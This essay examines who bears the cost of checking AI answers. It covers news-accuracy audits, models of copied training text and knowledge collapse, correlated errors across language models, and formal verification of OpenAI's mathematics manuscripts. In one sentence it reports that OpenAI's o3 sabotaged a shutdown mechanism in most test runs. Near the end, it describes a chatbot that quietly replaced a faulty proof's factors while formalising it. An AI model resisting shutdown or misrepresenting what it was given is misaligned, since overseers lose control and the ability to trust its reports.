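News organisations have a stake in what AI assistants do with their journalism. In the largest test so far, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to 30 common news questions. They collected the answers from the free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025. The BBC led the research, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated it. The results appeared in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

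| Significant issue | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, and the other three assistants had one in 30% to 37% of theirs. All four have changed since then, but the EBU was still citing the study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

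Few individual users could have done this work. The journalists reported that checking one answer could take several hours. Even at one hour each, 2,709 answers would take one person well over a year of full-time work. The broadcasters also had much more to lose than any one reader. The EBU report cites a survey in which 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. It also warns that assistants may draw readers away from publishers' own sites.

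Users can learn from the study how often such answers were wrong, but not whether their own answer is wrong. They can use the error rate to decide how much to spend on checking. If 20% of such answers are wrong, a user who would lose $200 on a false answer should be willing to spend up to $40 on a check, but several hours of work would usually cost more than that.

### Which claims does nobody have a stake in?

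Interested parties choose what to check. The BBC and EBU started from questions that people had searched for, then kept the 30 on which the most broadcasters had published content. Each prompt also asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. This suits a study of how assistants treat public broadcasters' journalism, but it leaves out subjects the broadcasters hadn't covered.

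The harm from an error may also be spread across so many people that no one has enough at stake to check. Suppose a chatbot misstates the rules for a small tax refund, and 100,000 people lose $10 each. Together they lose $1 million, but none of them would pay $300 for a thorough check. No newspaper's reputation suffers, and no opponent stands to gain by exposing the mistake.

Some organisations check claims in which they have no direct financial stake. Forum AI, a start-up, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about subjects including politics, healthcare and foreign affairs, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Nearly 36% of the chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 35% of their answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled sources. The press-freedom group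 RSF has also found that chatbots give users content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

Forum AI's head, Campbell Brown, said she wanted to hold the developers to account, and argued that they were "essentially grading their own homework". As a start-up that evaluates AI, Forum AI also benefits from the attention, and RSF's work on press freedom gives it a reason to care about state propaganda. So organisations can care about a whole class of errors even when no single error would be worth checking. But somebody has to care about that class, and elections and propaganda attract far more concern than tax refunds do.

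### When does an interested party publish?

The user who spends $300 to protect her own $500 has no financial reason to tell the others what she finds, and she has a reason to keep it from them if they are her competitors. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that information more often comes from actors who have market power or expect to gain it, because they can turn it into profit or competitive advantage. They expect the most powerful actors to keep some of it private. Their argument is based on economic theory, and they don't measure how many findings stay hidden.

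OpenAI, Epoch and the EBU all published their results, but we can't tell from these examples how often checkers keep their results secret, because we only hear about the checks that someone publishes. A company that tests ten AI products before buying one may learn a great deal about the other nine and never tell anyone.

Publication also helped these three organisations. Developers can compare their models on a benchmark only if they all use it, so OpenAI would have gained little by quietly abandoning SWE-bench Verified while its rivals kept reporting scores. Epoch had to explain why scores on the new version of FrontierMath would differ from the old ones. The press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) shows that the EBU and its members want regulators to act, and a secret study couldn't persuade them. Opposing counsel likewise can't use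 an invented case to win the argument without telling the judge about it. The company choosing an AI product, however, can use its findings to buy a better one without publishing them.

Publishing a headline result doesn't always give others enough information to check it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded to Forum AI's study by saying it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data.

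### Do interested checkers favour one result?

OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed. That sample was likely to include tests that wrongly reject correct solutions, since those tests make models fail. Problems whose tests wrongly accept bad solutions are easier to pass, so they were likely to be among the 362 that OpenAI left out. The audit could therefore find many flaws that made models look worse than they were, and few that made them look better. This was a reasonable way to find out why scores had stalled, but it also suited OpenAI because it sells models.

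Other parts of the same work went against OpenAI's interests. OpenAI reported that its own GPT-5.2 had been trained on some of the problems and solutions, as had the models it tested from Anthropic and Google, so their scores overstated their ability. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Later it audited that set too and found serious flaws in about 30% of the 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. Epoch's revision was embarrassing because Epoch had written and vetted the faulty problems itself.

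The broadcasters' study is similarly mixed. The EBU wants AI rules to recognise public broadcasters as "anchors of trust", and its members' own journalists graded the answers. But the broadcasters removed the blocks that normally keep assistants away from their content, and they didn't choose questions for their difficulty. They also reported that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the BBC's two rounds of testing.

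The checkers' interests show most clearly in what they count as a failure. The EBU's 45% failure rate includes answers with poor attribution, which matters more to a publisher than to a reader who only wants to know how many countries will host the World Cup. Counting only accuracy problems, the rate is 20%. Forum AI reported that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. In both studies, the headline figure is more than twice the one a reader would use as p.

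In large tests, publishing only the most damaging result would mislead readers far less than a broad definition of failure can. Suppose five organisations each test 3,000 answers from a system that is wrong 20% of the time, and only the one with the worst result publishes. The published error rate would average about 21%. If each organisation tested only 100 answers, it would average about 25%.

A checker's motives also matter less when the finding is easy to confirm. Anyone with access to a legal database can verify that a cited case doesn't exist, even if the lawyer who pointed it out stands to gain $25,000. A programmer can open the SWE-bench test and see that it requires a name that doesn't appear in the problem. But confirming that 45% of news answers have significant issues would require grading a large sample again, and few people have enough at stake to pay for that.

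## What happens when AI learns from people who no longer check?

An unchecked error can spread beyond the people who first relied on it. People copy AI answers into reports, web pages and code. Developers train new AI systems on such text, and those systems may repeat the error to everyone who asks. If people also ask an AI instead of investigating for themselves, they write less text based on their own findings. The calculations so far have treated each claim separately, so they can't show the long-term effects.

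### Rogers' paradox

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers studied a similar process, in which people learn either from the world or from each other. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) explains his model in simple terms. An individual learner spends effort to find out what currently works best. A social learner avoids that effort by copying a random member of the previous generation, and is wrong if that person was wrong or if the world has changed since.

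Let k be the cost of finding out, as a share of what a right answer is worth, and let a be the chance that a copied answer is right. For every dollar a right answer is worth, a learner earns 1 − k and a copier earns a on average. Copying spreads as long as a is above 1 − k. But as it spreads, fewer people bring in new information, so more copies are out of date. It stops spreading when both groups do equally well:

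- a = 1 − k

If a right answer is worth $10 and finding out costs $3, k is 0.3. Copies end up right 70% of the time, and everyone earns $7 on average, which is what they would earn if nobody could copy. This is Rogers' paradox: copying spreads because it is cheap, yet the population ends up no better off. (Informed and uninformed traders end up level in Grossman and Stiglitz's market for the same reason.)

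In 2007 Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda proposed *critical social learning* as a solution. People copy an answer, check it, and work out their own only if the copied one is wrong. This raises the average payoff because each check brings in information about the world. Many answers are also easier to check than to find, which helps. For example, running code usually takes less effort than writing it.

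### An AI that copies the population

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system to a simulation of 1,000 people. In each round there was a 1% chance that the best behaviour changed. Attempts to find the best behaviour succeeded about 63% of the time, after a penalty for trying. Asking the AI carried no penalty, and its answers were right as often as the population had been in the previous round. People with the right behaviour were more likely to survive, and newcomers used the same way of learning as the survivors.

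In the long run, 58% of the population had the right behaviour, whether or not people could ask the AI. That share stayed the same when the AI was made even easier to use compared with copying other people. It also stayed the same when the AI was withdrawn whenever people would do better on their own, although they then relied on it much less. Critical social learning raised the share, but by less when the world changed quickly. In Collins and colleagues' version of this strategy, people get a second chance whenever the AI is wrong, and discovering the error takes no effort. Their result therefore can't show how easy checking has to be for this strategy to help.

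In another version of the model, using the AI made people worse at finding things out. Each use reduced a person's chance of success by a tenth, so ten uses would cut it from 63% to about 22%. The population ended up less well informed than when people checked the AI's answers without losing their skills. When people could also learn from each other, at a higher cost, they turned away from the AI and the population stayed well informed.

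### When people's text trains the next system

Le's own model adds the training data. Each fact has a probability u of changing between one AI system and the next. Some people find out the facts they need themselves, and the rest ask the current system. They all write down what they believe, and developers train the next system on this text and on text that the AI wrote directly. Each system is right as often as its training text.

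Let f be the share of training text from people who found out for themselves. If the AI copies the rest perfectly, its accuracy changes from one system to the next as follows:

- next a = (1 − u) × (f + (1 − f)a)

The table shows where accuracy settles if 5% of facts change each time and the AI writes none of the training text directly. A right answer is again worth $10, and finding out costs $3.

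| People who find out for themselves | Accuracy of the AI | Average payoff from asking | Average payoff for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | $9.50 | $7.00 |
| 50% | 90% | $9.05 | $8.02 |
| 25% | 83% | $8.26 | $7.95 |
| 12% | 70% | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| 5% | 49% | $4.87 | $4.98 |

When the AI is new and everyone still finds things out for themselves, asking it pays $9.50 and finding out pays $7, so people switch to asking. The average payoff would be highest, at $8.11, if about 38% kept finding out. But anyone in that 38% could earn $8.78 by asking, so people keep switching until only 12% still find things out. Those who ask are free-riding on those who find out, whose text keeps the AI accurate. In Le's simulation of 4,000 people, the average payoff likewise rises after the AI arrives and then falls back to $7.

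In the last row, people overestimate the AI's accuracy. They keep asking it when they would do better to find out for themselves, and they end up worse off than without the AI. The 70% limit therefore holds only if people notice how often the AI is wrong. The same condition separates free-riding from assumed verification.

The more of its own training data the AI writes, the more people have to find out facts for themselves to keep it at 70%. When it writes 60% of the text, 31% of people have to do so. When it writes more than about 88%, asking it is no longer worthwhile. Some people have to keep finding out for themselves even if no fact ever changes, because copying also loses information. If each copy loses 5% of facts, about 10% of the text has to come from people who found out for themselves.

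An AI that gives the majority answer in its training text needs more of that text to come from people who check. The required share rises from 12% to 32% because the old answer stays in the majority for a while after a fact changes. Accuracy still settles at 70%.

### How cheap does a check have to be?

Now suppose people can also ask the AI, check its answer, and find out for themselves if it is wrong. When the AI is right 70% of the time, asking first saves them the $3 in 70% of cases, or $2.10 on average. Asking and checking therefore beats finding out directly if a check costs less than $2.10. With the cost of a check, c, also measured as a share of what a right answer is worth, Le's condition is:

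- c < k(1 − k)

If checks are this cheap, nobody finds out without asking first, and the population divides into people who check and people who don't. When the AI is wrong, a check replaces a worthless answer with one worth $10, at an extra cost of $3. The check is then worth $7. If it costs 50 cents, people are indifferent when the AI is wrong 0.50/7 = 7.1% of the time. In general, accuracy settles at:

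- a = 1 − c/(1 − k)

In the example, this gives 93%, and everyone earns about $9.29. The private rule applies again, with L = $7, and the remaining error rate is c/L, as it was for the $2 claim. Le shows that this outcome is stable. If more people checked, the AI would become more accurate, checking would pay less, and some people would stop checking.

The share of people who check, calculated from Le's formulas, is high when checking takes little effort. The table is for the case where the AI writes none of the training text directly.

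| Cost of a check | Accuracy of the AI | Average payoff | People who check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 93% | $9.29 | 68% |
| $1.00 | 86% | $8.57 | 32% |
| $2.00 | 71% | $7.14 | 13% |
| $2.10 or more | 70% | $7.00 | None (12% find out without asking) |

If the AI wrote 30% of the text, 98% of people would have to check to keep accuracy at 93%. If it wrote 60%, everyone would check and accuracy would still be only 88%. Checking would still be worthwhile for each person, but a stable outcome in which nearly everyone checks looks demanding compared with what happened in the workplaces and courts described earlier.

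The paradox is weaker when costs are unequal. Suppose the cost of finding out is spread evenly across people from $0 to $6, and the AI writes 30% of the text. If nobody checks, the AI's accuracy settles at 81%. People who can find out for less than $1.90 do so, and the rest ask the AI. The average payoff is $8.40, compared with $7 without the AI. Most of the gain goes to people with high costs. Someone who would have to pay $6 to find out gains $4.10, while those who still find out gain nothing.

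Le hasn't tested these population results on real users. They come from equations and simulations of the same equations, so their agreement shows that the algebra is right, not that people behave this way. The model also leaves out much of what developers can do, such as paying experts to write training text, discarding text they suspect an AI wrote, or letting the system look up facts when someone asks.

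### Outdated answers in real language models

Le tested how copied text affects accuracy, using small language models. In one experiment, 2,000 invented people each lived in one of 50 cities, and some moved between generations of the model. Each generation learned partly from text written by the previous generation and partly from new text. The new text gave people's current cities, but it mentioned some people often and others rarely or not at all.

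When 30% of the text was new, models that restarted from the same base each time named the right city for 19% of people if nobody moved. If 40% of people moved each time, these models named the right city for 12% of people and a city where the person used to live for another 8%. Models that learned only from new text named the right city for slightly over half of the people at every rate of moving, and gave outdated answers for at most 3%.

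Models that built on the previous generation did better than those that started afresh, getting 65% of answers right when nobody moved. They also retained more old information, and gave outdated answers for 21% of people at the fastest rate of change.

Adding new text can stop the decline without restoring everything. In a simpler experiment, Le trained a word-counting model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then on its own output. After twelve generations, the training text contained only 20% of the original rare words. With 10% new text in each generation, that figure levelled off at about 50%. Le's largest model had only 125 million parameters, so these results show that the mechanism works but not how large the effect would be in a commercial AI system.

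### When AI advice replaces effort

In Le's model, the AI becomes less accurate as people stop finding things out. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a different danger, in which the AI's advice stays accurate but people lose the knowledge they need to use it.

A good decision in their model requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as a patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case to help her patient learns about both, and other doctors can use what she learns about the disease. If an AI explains the patient's condition to her, she makes less effort and produces less of this general knowledge. The doctor in the earlier example opened a study to see whether its patients resembled hers. If the AI made that comparison for her, she would lose that reason to open the study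 and would then miss any error in the summary.

Let X be the precision of the general knowledge that everyone shares, and Y the precision of what a person knows about her own case. G turns precision into the chance that a belief is accurate enough to act on. In the simplest version:

- payoff = G(X) × G(Y) − cost of effort

Effort and AI advice both raise Y, so better advice makes effort less valuable. General knowledge makes effort more valuable, because knowing about the case is useless without it. General knowledge also goes out of date at a rate that depends on d, the amount of change in the world:

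- 1/(next X) = 1/(X + knowledge added by effort) + d

Less effort leads to less general knowledge, which makes effort even less worthwhile. Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for effort. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, ε, where a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about ε%.

Suppose X is already small and then halves. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter, because there is less knowledge to go out of date, while the reward for effort falls by about 29%. Knowledge recovers if ε is below 4 and keeps shrinking towards zero if ε is above 4. For example, if ε is 2, people make half as much effort as before, which is more than the quarter needed. If ε is 6, they make only an eighth as much, which is too little.

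When ε is above 4 and the AI's accuracy is below a certain level, a community keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough of it. Once accuracy passes that level, every community loses its general knowledge, which Acemoglu and colleagues call complete collapse. When ε is below 4, general knowledge does not collapse, but better advice still reduces it. In both cases, improving the advice can make people better off at first, but beyond some point it makes them worse off.

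Acemoglu and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to limit the accuracy of AI advice by adding random noise. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, a regulator would first suppress the advice completely until people had rebuilt their knowledge. The second is to get better at collecting and sharing what people learn, which always makes people better off in the model. But this remedy has limits, because the accuracy of AI advice that a very large community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the community's size.

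### How plausible is the collapse?

An elasticity above 4 means that if the reward for effort fell by 10%, people would cut their effort by more than a third. That may be realistic for opening a cited source, which a busy reader can easily skip. It is less likely for medical training, where professional standards set a minimum, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the result depends centrally on this elasticity, which has not been measured. They also argue that people may spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn, and that the central mechanism would fail if people did this systematically. Measuring the elasticity will take care, because Kallel and El Louadi define it as how much effort responds to the AI's accuracy, while the threshold of 4 applies to how much effort responds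 to its reward.

They also question the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension where AI systems generate useful data, such as proofs that a computer can verify. General knowledge then falls to a low level instead of zero.

The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the theory, but Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be doing the same reasoning elsewhere, such as in private chats and company documents. Even so, the public would lose the benefit of solutions worked out in private chats, because others can't read them.

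### Can people end up worse off than without AI?

In Le's model with equal costs, people who know how accurate the AI is end up no worse off than before it arrived, because someone who finds out for herself earns $7 whatever the others do. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) reach a bleaker result in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* because people in their model depend on each other's work.

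Suppose two people work together and split the value of what they produce equally. Human work costs $2 in effort and produces $4.50, so if both do their own work, each earns $2.50. Using AI costs $1.50. AI work is also worth $4.50 when nobody uses it, but its value falls towards $2.50 as more people do. If half of people use AI, its work is worth $3.50. Someone who switches to AI then saves 50 cents of effort and bears half of the $1 loss in quality, so switching leaves her no better or worse off. Everyone now earns $2.25 on average, including people who still do their own work, because their partners may be using AI.

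Baumann and colleagues prove that whenever human work and AI use coexist in this way, people are worse off than without AI. But AI makes them better off at tasks that nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing meetings. Even then, problems can arise if people carry the habit of using AI over to other tasks. The model assumes a rate at which quality falls with use, and it doesn't let people check the AI's work. The losses might be smaller if they could.

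AI advice can also lead to worse decisions when nobody else is involved. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a person who receives advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. They measure the quality of the decision, leaving out the effort that went into it. Advice never lowers this quality when there are only two possible situations, but with three it can make the person confident enough to skip a test that would have improved the decision.

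The guarantee for two situations requires the cost of information to depend in a particular way on how much uncertainty it removes. It doesn't hold for the running example, where a check costs $2 however unsure the user is. She normally checks every claim and uses no false ones. Suppose AI advice sorts the claims into two groups, with about 92% in a group where each claim has a 0.9% chance of being false and 8% in a group where the chance is 50%. She now checks only the second group. This saves her about $1.83 per claim in checking and loses her about $1.65 in errors, so she is better off, although 0.8% of the claims are now false and unchecked. Anyone who relies on her text gets those errors without saving any effort, and so does an AI system trained on it.

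### Observations that could test the models

| Assumption | Result that depends on it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| New AI systems learn from copied text that nobody has checked | Accuracy settles at 1 − k (Le) | Outdated answers are no more common on subjects where AI has written much of the text |
| People go back to finding out when the AI gets worse | Accuracy settles at 1 − k (Le) | People ask just as often after accuracy falls |
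| Effort responds very strongly to its reward | General knowledge can vanish (Acemoglu and colleagues) | People make nearly as much effort when advice improves |
| The effort people save doesn't produce other shared knowledge | General knowledge shrinks (Acemoglu and colleagues) | The same people publish more elsewhere |

The first test needs facts that changed at about the same time, since an AI system can also be out of date because its training ended before the change.

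A company that regularly retrains an AI assistant on its own documents could study most of the loop at once. It knows when its prices, rules and product details change, so it can tell outdated answers from other errors. For a random half of its topics, it could require staff to confirm the assistant's answers before copying them into a document, then compare the accuracy of later versions of the assistant on the two halves. If Le is right about the effect of copied text, the assistant should give fewer outdated answers on the topics where staff had to check. The company could then lift the requirement and see whether staff keep checking those topics or stop because the answers have become more reliable.

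## Does making checks cheaper, or giving them to AI, solve the problem?

If a check of the $2 claim cost only $1, the claim would go unchecked 10% of the time in a large group, instead of 20%. The chance that nobody checks is close to c/(pL), so it falls in proportion to the cost. For 100 users who still decide independently:

| Cost of one check | Chance that nobody checks | Expected number of checks | Expected cost to the group |
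|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 20% | 1.6 | $200 |
| $1.00 | 10% | 2.3 | $100 |
| $0.10 | 1% | 4.5 | $10 |

Cheaper checks reduce the damage from free-riding but don't end it, and the same is true in Le's model of AI trained on its users' text. At any price, the group still pays 100 times the cost of one shared check, because its members wait for each other. A moderate saving wouldn't help with the $50 check, since nobody would make it even if its cost fell to $12. At $9, a lone user would make it, but in a group of 100 there would be about a 90% chance that nobody did.

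These figures hold the number of claims fixed. AI also makes claims cheaper to write, so more of them compete for the same checkers.

### When writing gets cheaper faster than checking

Wolfgang Kuhle modelled this competition in *AI-Augmented Research*. Readers again choose between ignoring, trusting and checking a paper, but now they know each author's reputation ρ, the chance that a paper by that author is correct. If a correct result is worth V and a wrong one does damage D, the private rule makes checking better than trusting when (1 − ρ)D is above c. Checking beats ignoring when ρV is above c. Readers therefore:

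- ignore authors with ρ below c/V
- check authors with ρ between c/V and 1 − c/D
- trust authors with ρ above 1 − c/D

With V = 1, D = 2 and c = 0.2, readers check authors with reputations from 0.2 to 0.9. If c rises to 0.5, they check only those from 0.5 to 0.75.

Readers have limited attention, so time spent checking one paper is unavailable for others. That time becomes more valuable as the number of papers grows, so readers give up more with each check. The table below applies Kuhle's formulas to the values in his illustration, with equal numbers of authors at every level of reputation. An author whose papers readers always use writes twice as many papers as one whom readers ignore.

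| Cost of writing (first row = 100) | Cost of a check | Reputations that readers check | Share of papers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.90 | 73% |
| 37 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.675 | 3% |

Readers check the same number of papers in every row, but the total number of papers keeps growing. As the effort needed to write a paper approaches zero, so does the share that readers check, and they decide whether to use a paper by its author's reputation alone. In the last row, readers trust an author whose papers are wrong 30% of the time.

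The trend can also reverse, with readers checking a wider range of authors, if AI reduces the attention a check takes by a larger proportion than it reduces the effort of writing. In one of Kuhle's scenarios, readers check every paper by the time writing takes half as much effort and a check takes a quarter as much attention.

The model uses no data, but Kuhle cites one experiment that fits it. Huber and colleagues (2022) sent referees the same paper with different author names. Of the referees who saw only the Nobel laureate co-author's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only a junior co-author's name. This shows that reputation affects referees' verdicts, but not that referees check famous authors' work less.

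Two of the model's assumptions make it optimistic. It assumes that readers draw on a common pool of attention and never wait for each other to check, so any free-riding would add to the shortage. It also assumes that reputations stay fixed, but an author who knows that nobody checks her papers any more might start to cut corners.

### The gap between doing and checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, extends the comparison from research papers to all work. They call the difference between two shares of tasks the *measurability gap*:

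- the share that AI can do for less than a person's wage
- minus the share whose results people can afford to check

If AI could do 70% of tasks and people could afford to check 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points. But the share of tasks that AI could do and people couldn't afford to check could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

In the model, a check costs the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the truth to come out, divided by her experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years. Experience shortens the wait because an expert can often tell early how things will turn out. But if someone with twice the experience charges more than twice the wage, her checks cost more than those of the less experienced checker.

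Catalini and colleagues predict that the gap will widen. More computing power makes AI cheaper, while checking depends on human time and experience. They also expect AI to take over the routine work through which junior staff learn to check, and experts' checks to become training data for systems that replace those experts.

None of this has been measured. The widening follows from what the model assumes about the two costs. The experiments the paper cites, such as one in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, show how AI systems behave, not what it costs to check their work or whether that cost is rising. To find out, researchers would have to track the price of AI work and the time experts need to check it, for the same tasks over several years.

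Catalini and colleagues make an important exception for results that take much less effort to check than to produce or fully understand, such as mathematical proofs.

### Can AI do the checking?

An AI check that cost a cent would largely remove the waiting problem, because every user could run her own. If it caught 90% of false claims, only 0.5% of all claims would be false and undetected. No user of the $2 claim would pay for a further check, and each would lose about $1 on average, half as much as in the equilibrium without AI.

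Now suppose users believe the 90% figure, but the checker has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the claims and catches only half of the false ones. Users still stop checking, and each loses $5 on average instead of $2. A hundred users who all run this checker learn little more than one of them would. Catalini and colleagues also warn that AI checking makes the share of checked work look stable while shared errors accumulate.

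Kuhle calculates when shared errors take over a whole literature. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and careful papers find the right one with probability q = 80%, independently of each other. A share s of the papers simply adopt an AI's answer. Readers rely on a summary that reports the majority view. If the AI is wrong, only the careful papers can be right, so the summary is right as long as:

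- (1 − s)q > 1/2
- therefore s < 1 − 1/(2q) = 37.5%

If 375 of 1,000 papers copy the AI's wrong answer and 500 of the other 625 are right, exactly half of all the papers are right. Above a 37.5% share of AI-written papers, the summary is wrong whenever the AI is, and everyone who uses it makes the same mistake. If AI-written papers adopt the AI's answer only half the time and otherwise reach their own conclusions, the threshold doubles to 75% of all papers.

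An AI referee lowers the threshold. If it accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer but only a fraction r of those that disagree, the threshold becomes 1 − 1/(q(1 + r)), or about 17% when q is 80% and r is 50%. With the same q, the summary fails when r is below 25%, even if nobody uses AI to write. For example, suppose r is 20% and the AI gets a question wrong. Out of 1,000 careful papers on that question, the referee accepts all 200 wrong ones but only 160 of the 800 right ones.

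The outcome depends on how often correct dissent changes the referee's answer, which may vary greatly between fields. A referee that can follow a proof or rerun an analysis has a better reason to change its answer than one that only compares conclusions.

### How similar are the errors of different models?

Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' wrong answers in two collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time in one collection, against 13% expected by chance, and 60% of the time in the other. Some pairs were closely related, but accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors, so using better models doesn't necessarily make the mistakes more varied.

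In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote couldn't identify it. (A user without an answer key wouldn't know which model was best either, so the vote might still beat picking one at random.)

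*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined 568 forecasts by versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the three are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts removes only about 15% of the error variance. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate people whose errors correlate at 0.2 would remove 53%.

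*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement between models depends partly on how tempting each wrong option is. People fall for tempting options too, so high agreement doesn't prove that the models have copied each other or learned from the same text. The cause matters to someone building a better panel, but when the majority is wrong, a user who relies on it gets the wrong answer whatever the cause.

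There is less evidence on how accurately AI reviews other people's work. The most encouraging comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), which translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into a formal language. After people had reviewed the translations by hand, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol looked for mistakes. The models found errors in 11 of the 50 translations that the human reviewers had missed. In seven other cases, they found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

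AI was a useful second reader here. But the audit can't show how many errors the models also missed, and the creators still had to go through the findings themselves.

AI may make reviewers of whole papers too lenient. Kuhle reports that Russo and colleagues (2025) found that AI-assisted peer reviews raise papers' scores and their chances of acceptance. This could also be because AI helps reviewers see a paper's merits, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the higher scores alone.

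A direct test would plant known errors in texts by several models and give each text to several AI checkers. The catch rates would show how accurate the checkers are. If each checker did worse on texts written by its own model, that would suggest shared blind spots. The test would also need texts without errors, because a checker that objects to everything would catch every planted error.

### Formal proof and the 722 manuscripts

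Formal proof avoids the problem of shared blind spots. An author writes a theorem and every step of its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program tests whether each step follows. The program applies fixed rules, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Anyone with the code can rerun the test, which takes only some computing time, so users have little reason to wait for others to do it.

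In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results came without Lean proofs, so somebody has to read their proofs to check them.

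A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised 14 others. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found them in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

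The largest outside rerun of the Lean code seems to be in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026), which compiled 96 of OpenAI's projects to compare their structure with that of human proofs. In 40% of OpenAI's proofs, the intermediate claims made the proof longer than it would have been without them, compared with 13% in Lean's main library. This padding doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, but it makes the proof take longer for a person to read.

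Another outside survey, *What the Machine Invented* (2026), includes a table of which results have Lean code, but warns that its labels don't mean anyone has compiled the code. Someone who saw only the table could easily mistake it for a record of checks.

Specialists have sampled the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Kuhle's readers treat authors without a reputation the same way, but these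 manuscripts apparently avoided that treatment because they came from OpenAI.

Publishing a proof at least lets outsiders examine it. Later in October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so until then everyone else has to rely on a check they can't repeat.

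### What a formal proof leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement matches the claim in the paper. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) notes that code can compile even when it proves something weaker than the paper's theorem, or when the main theorem depends on a step that the author has marked as unfinished. One of OpenAI's manuscripts requires a two-dimensional object, but the Lean version omits this requirement. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the difference in its documentation.

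The written proof can also be wrong when the Lean proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead. The code compiled, which confirmed the claim, but anyone who took this as a check of the written proof would have been misled.

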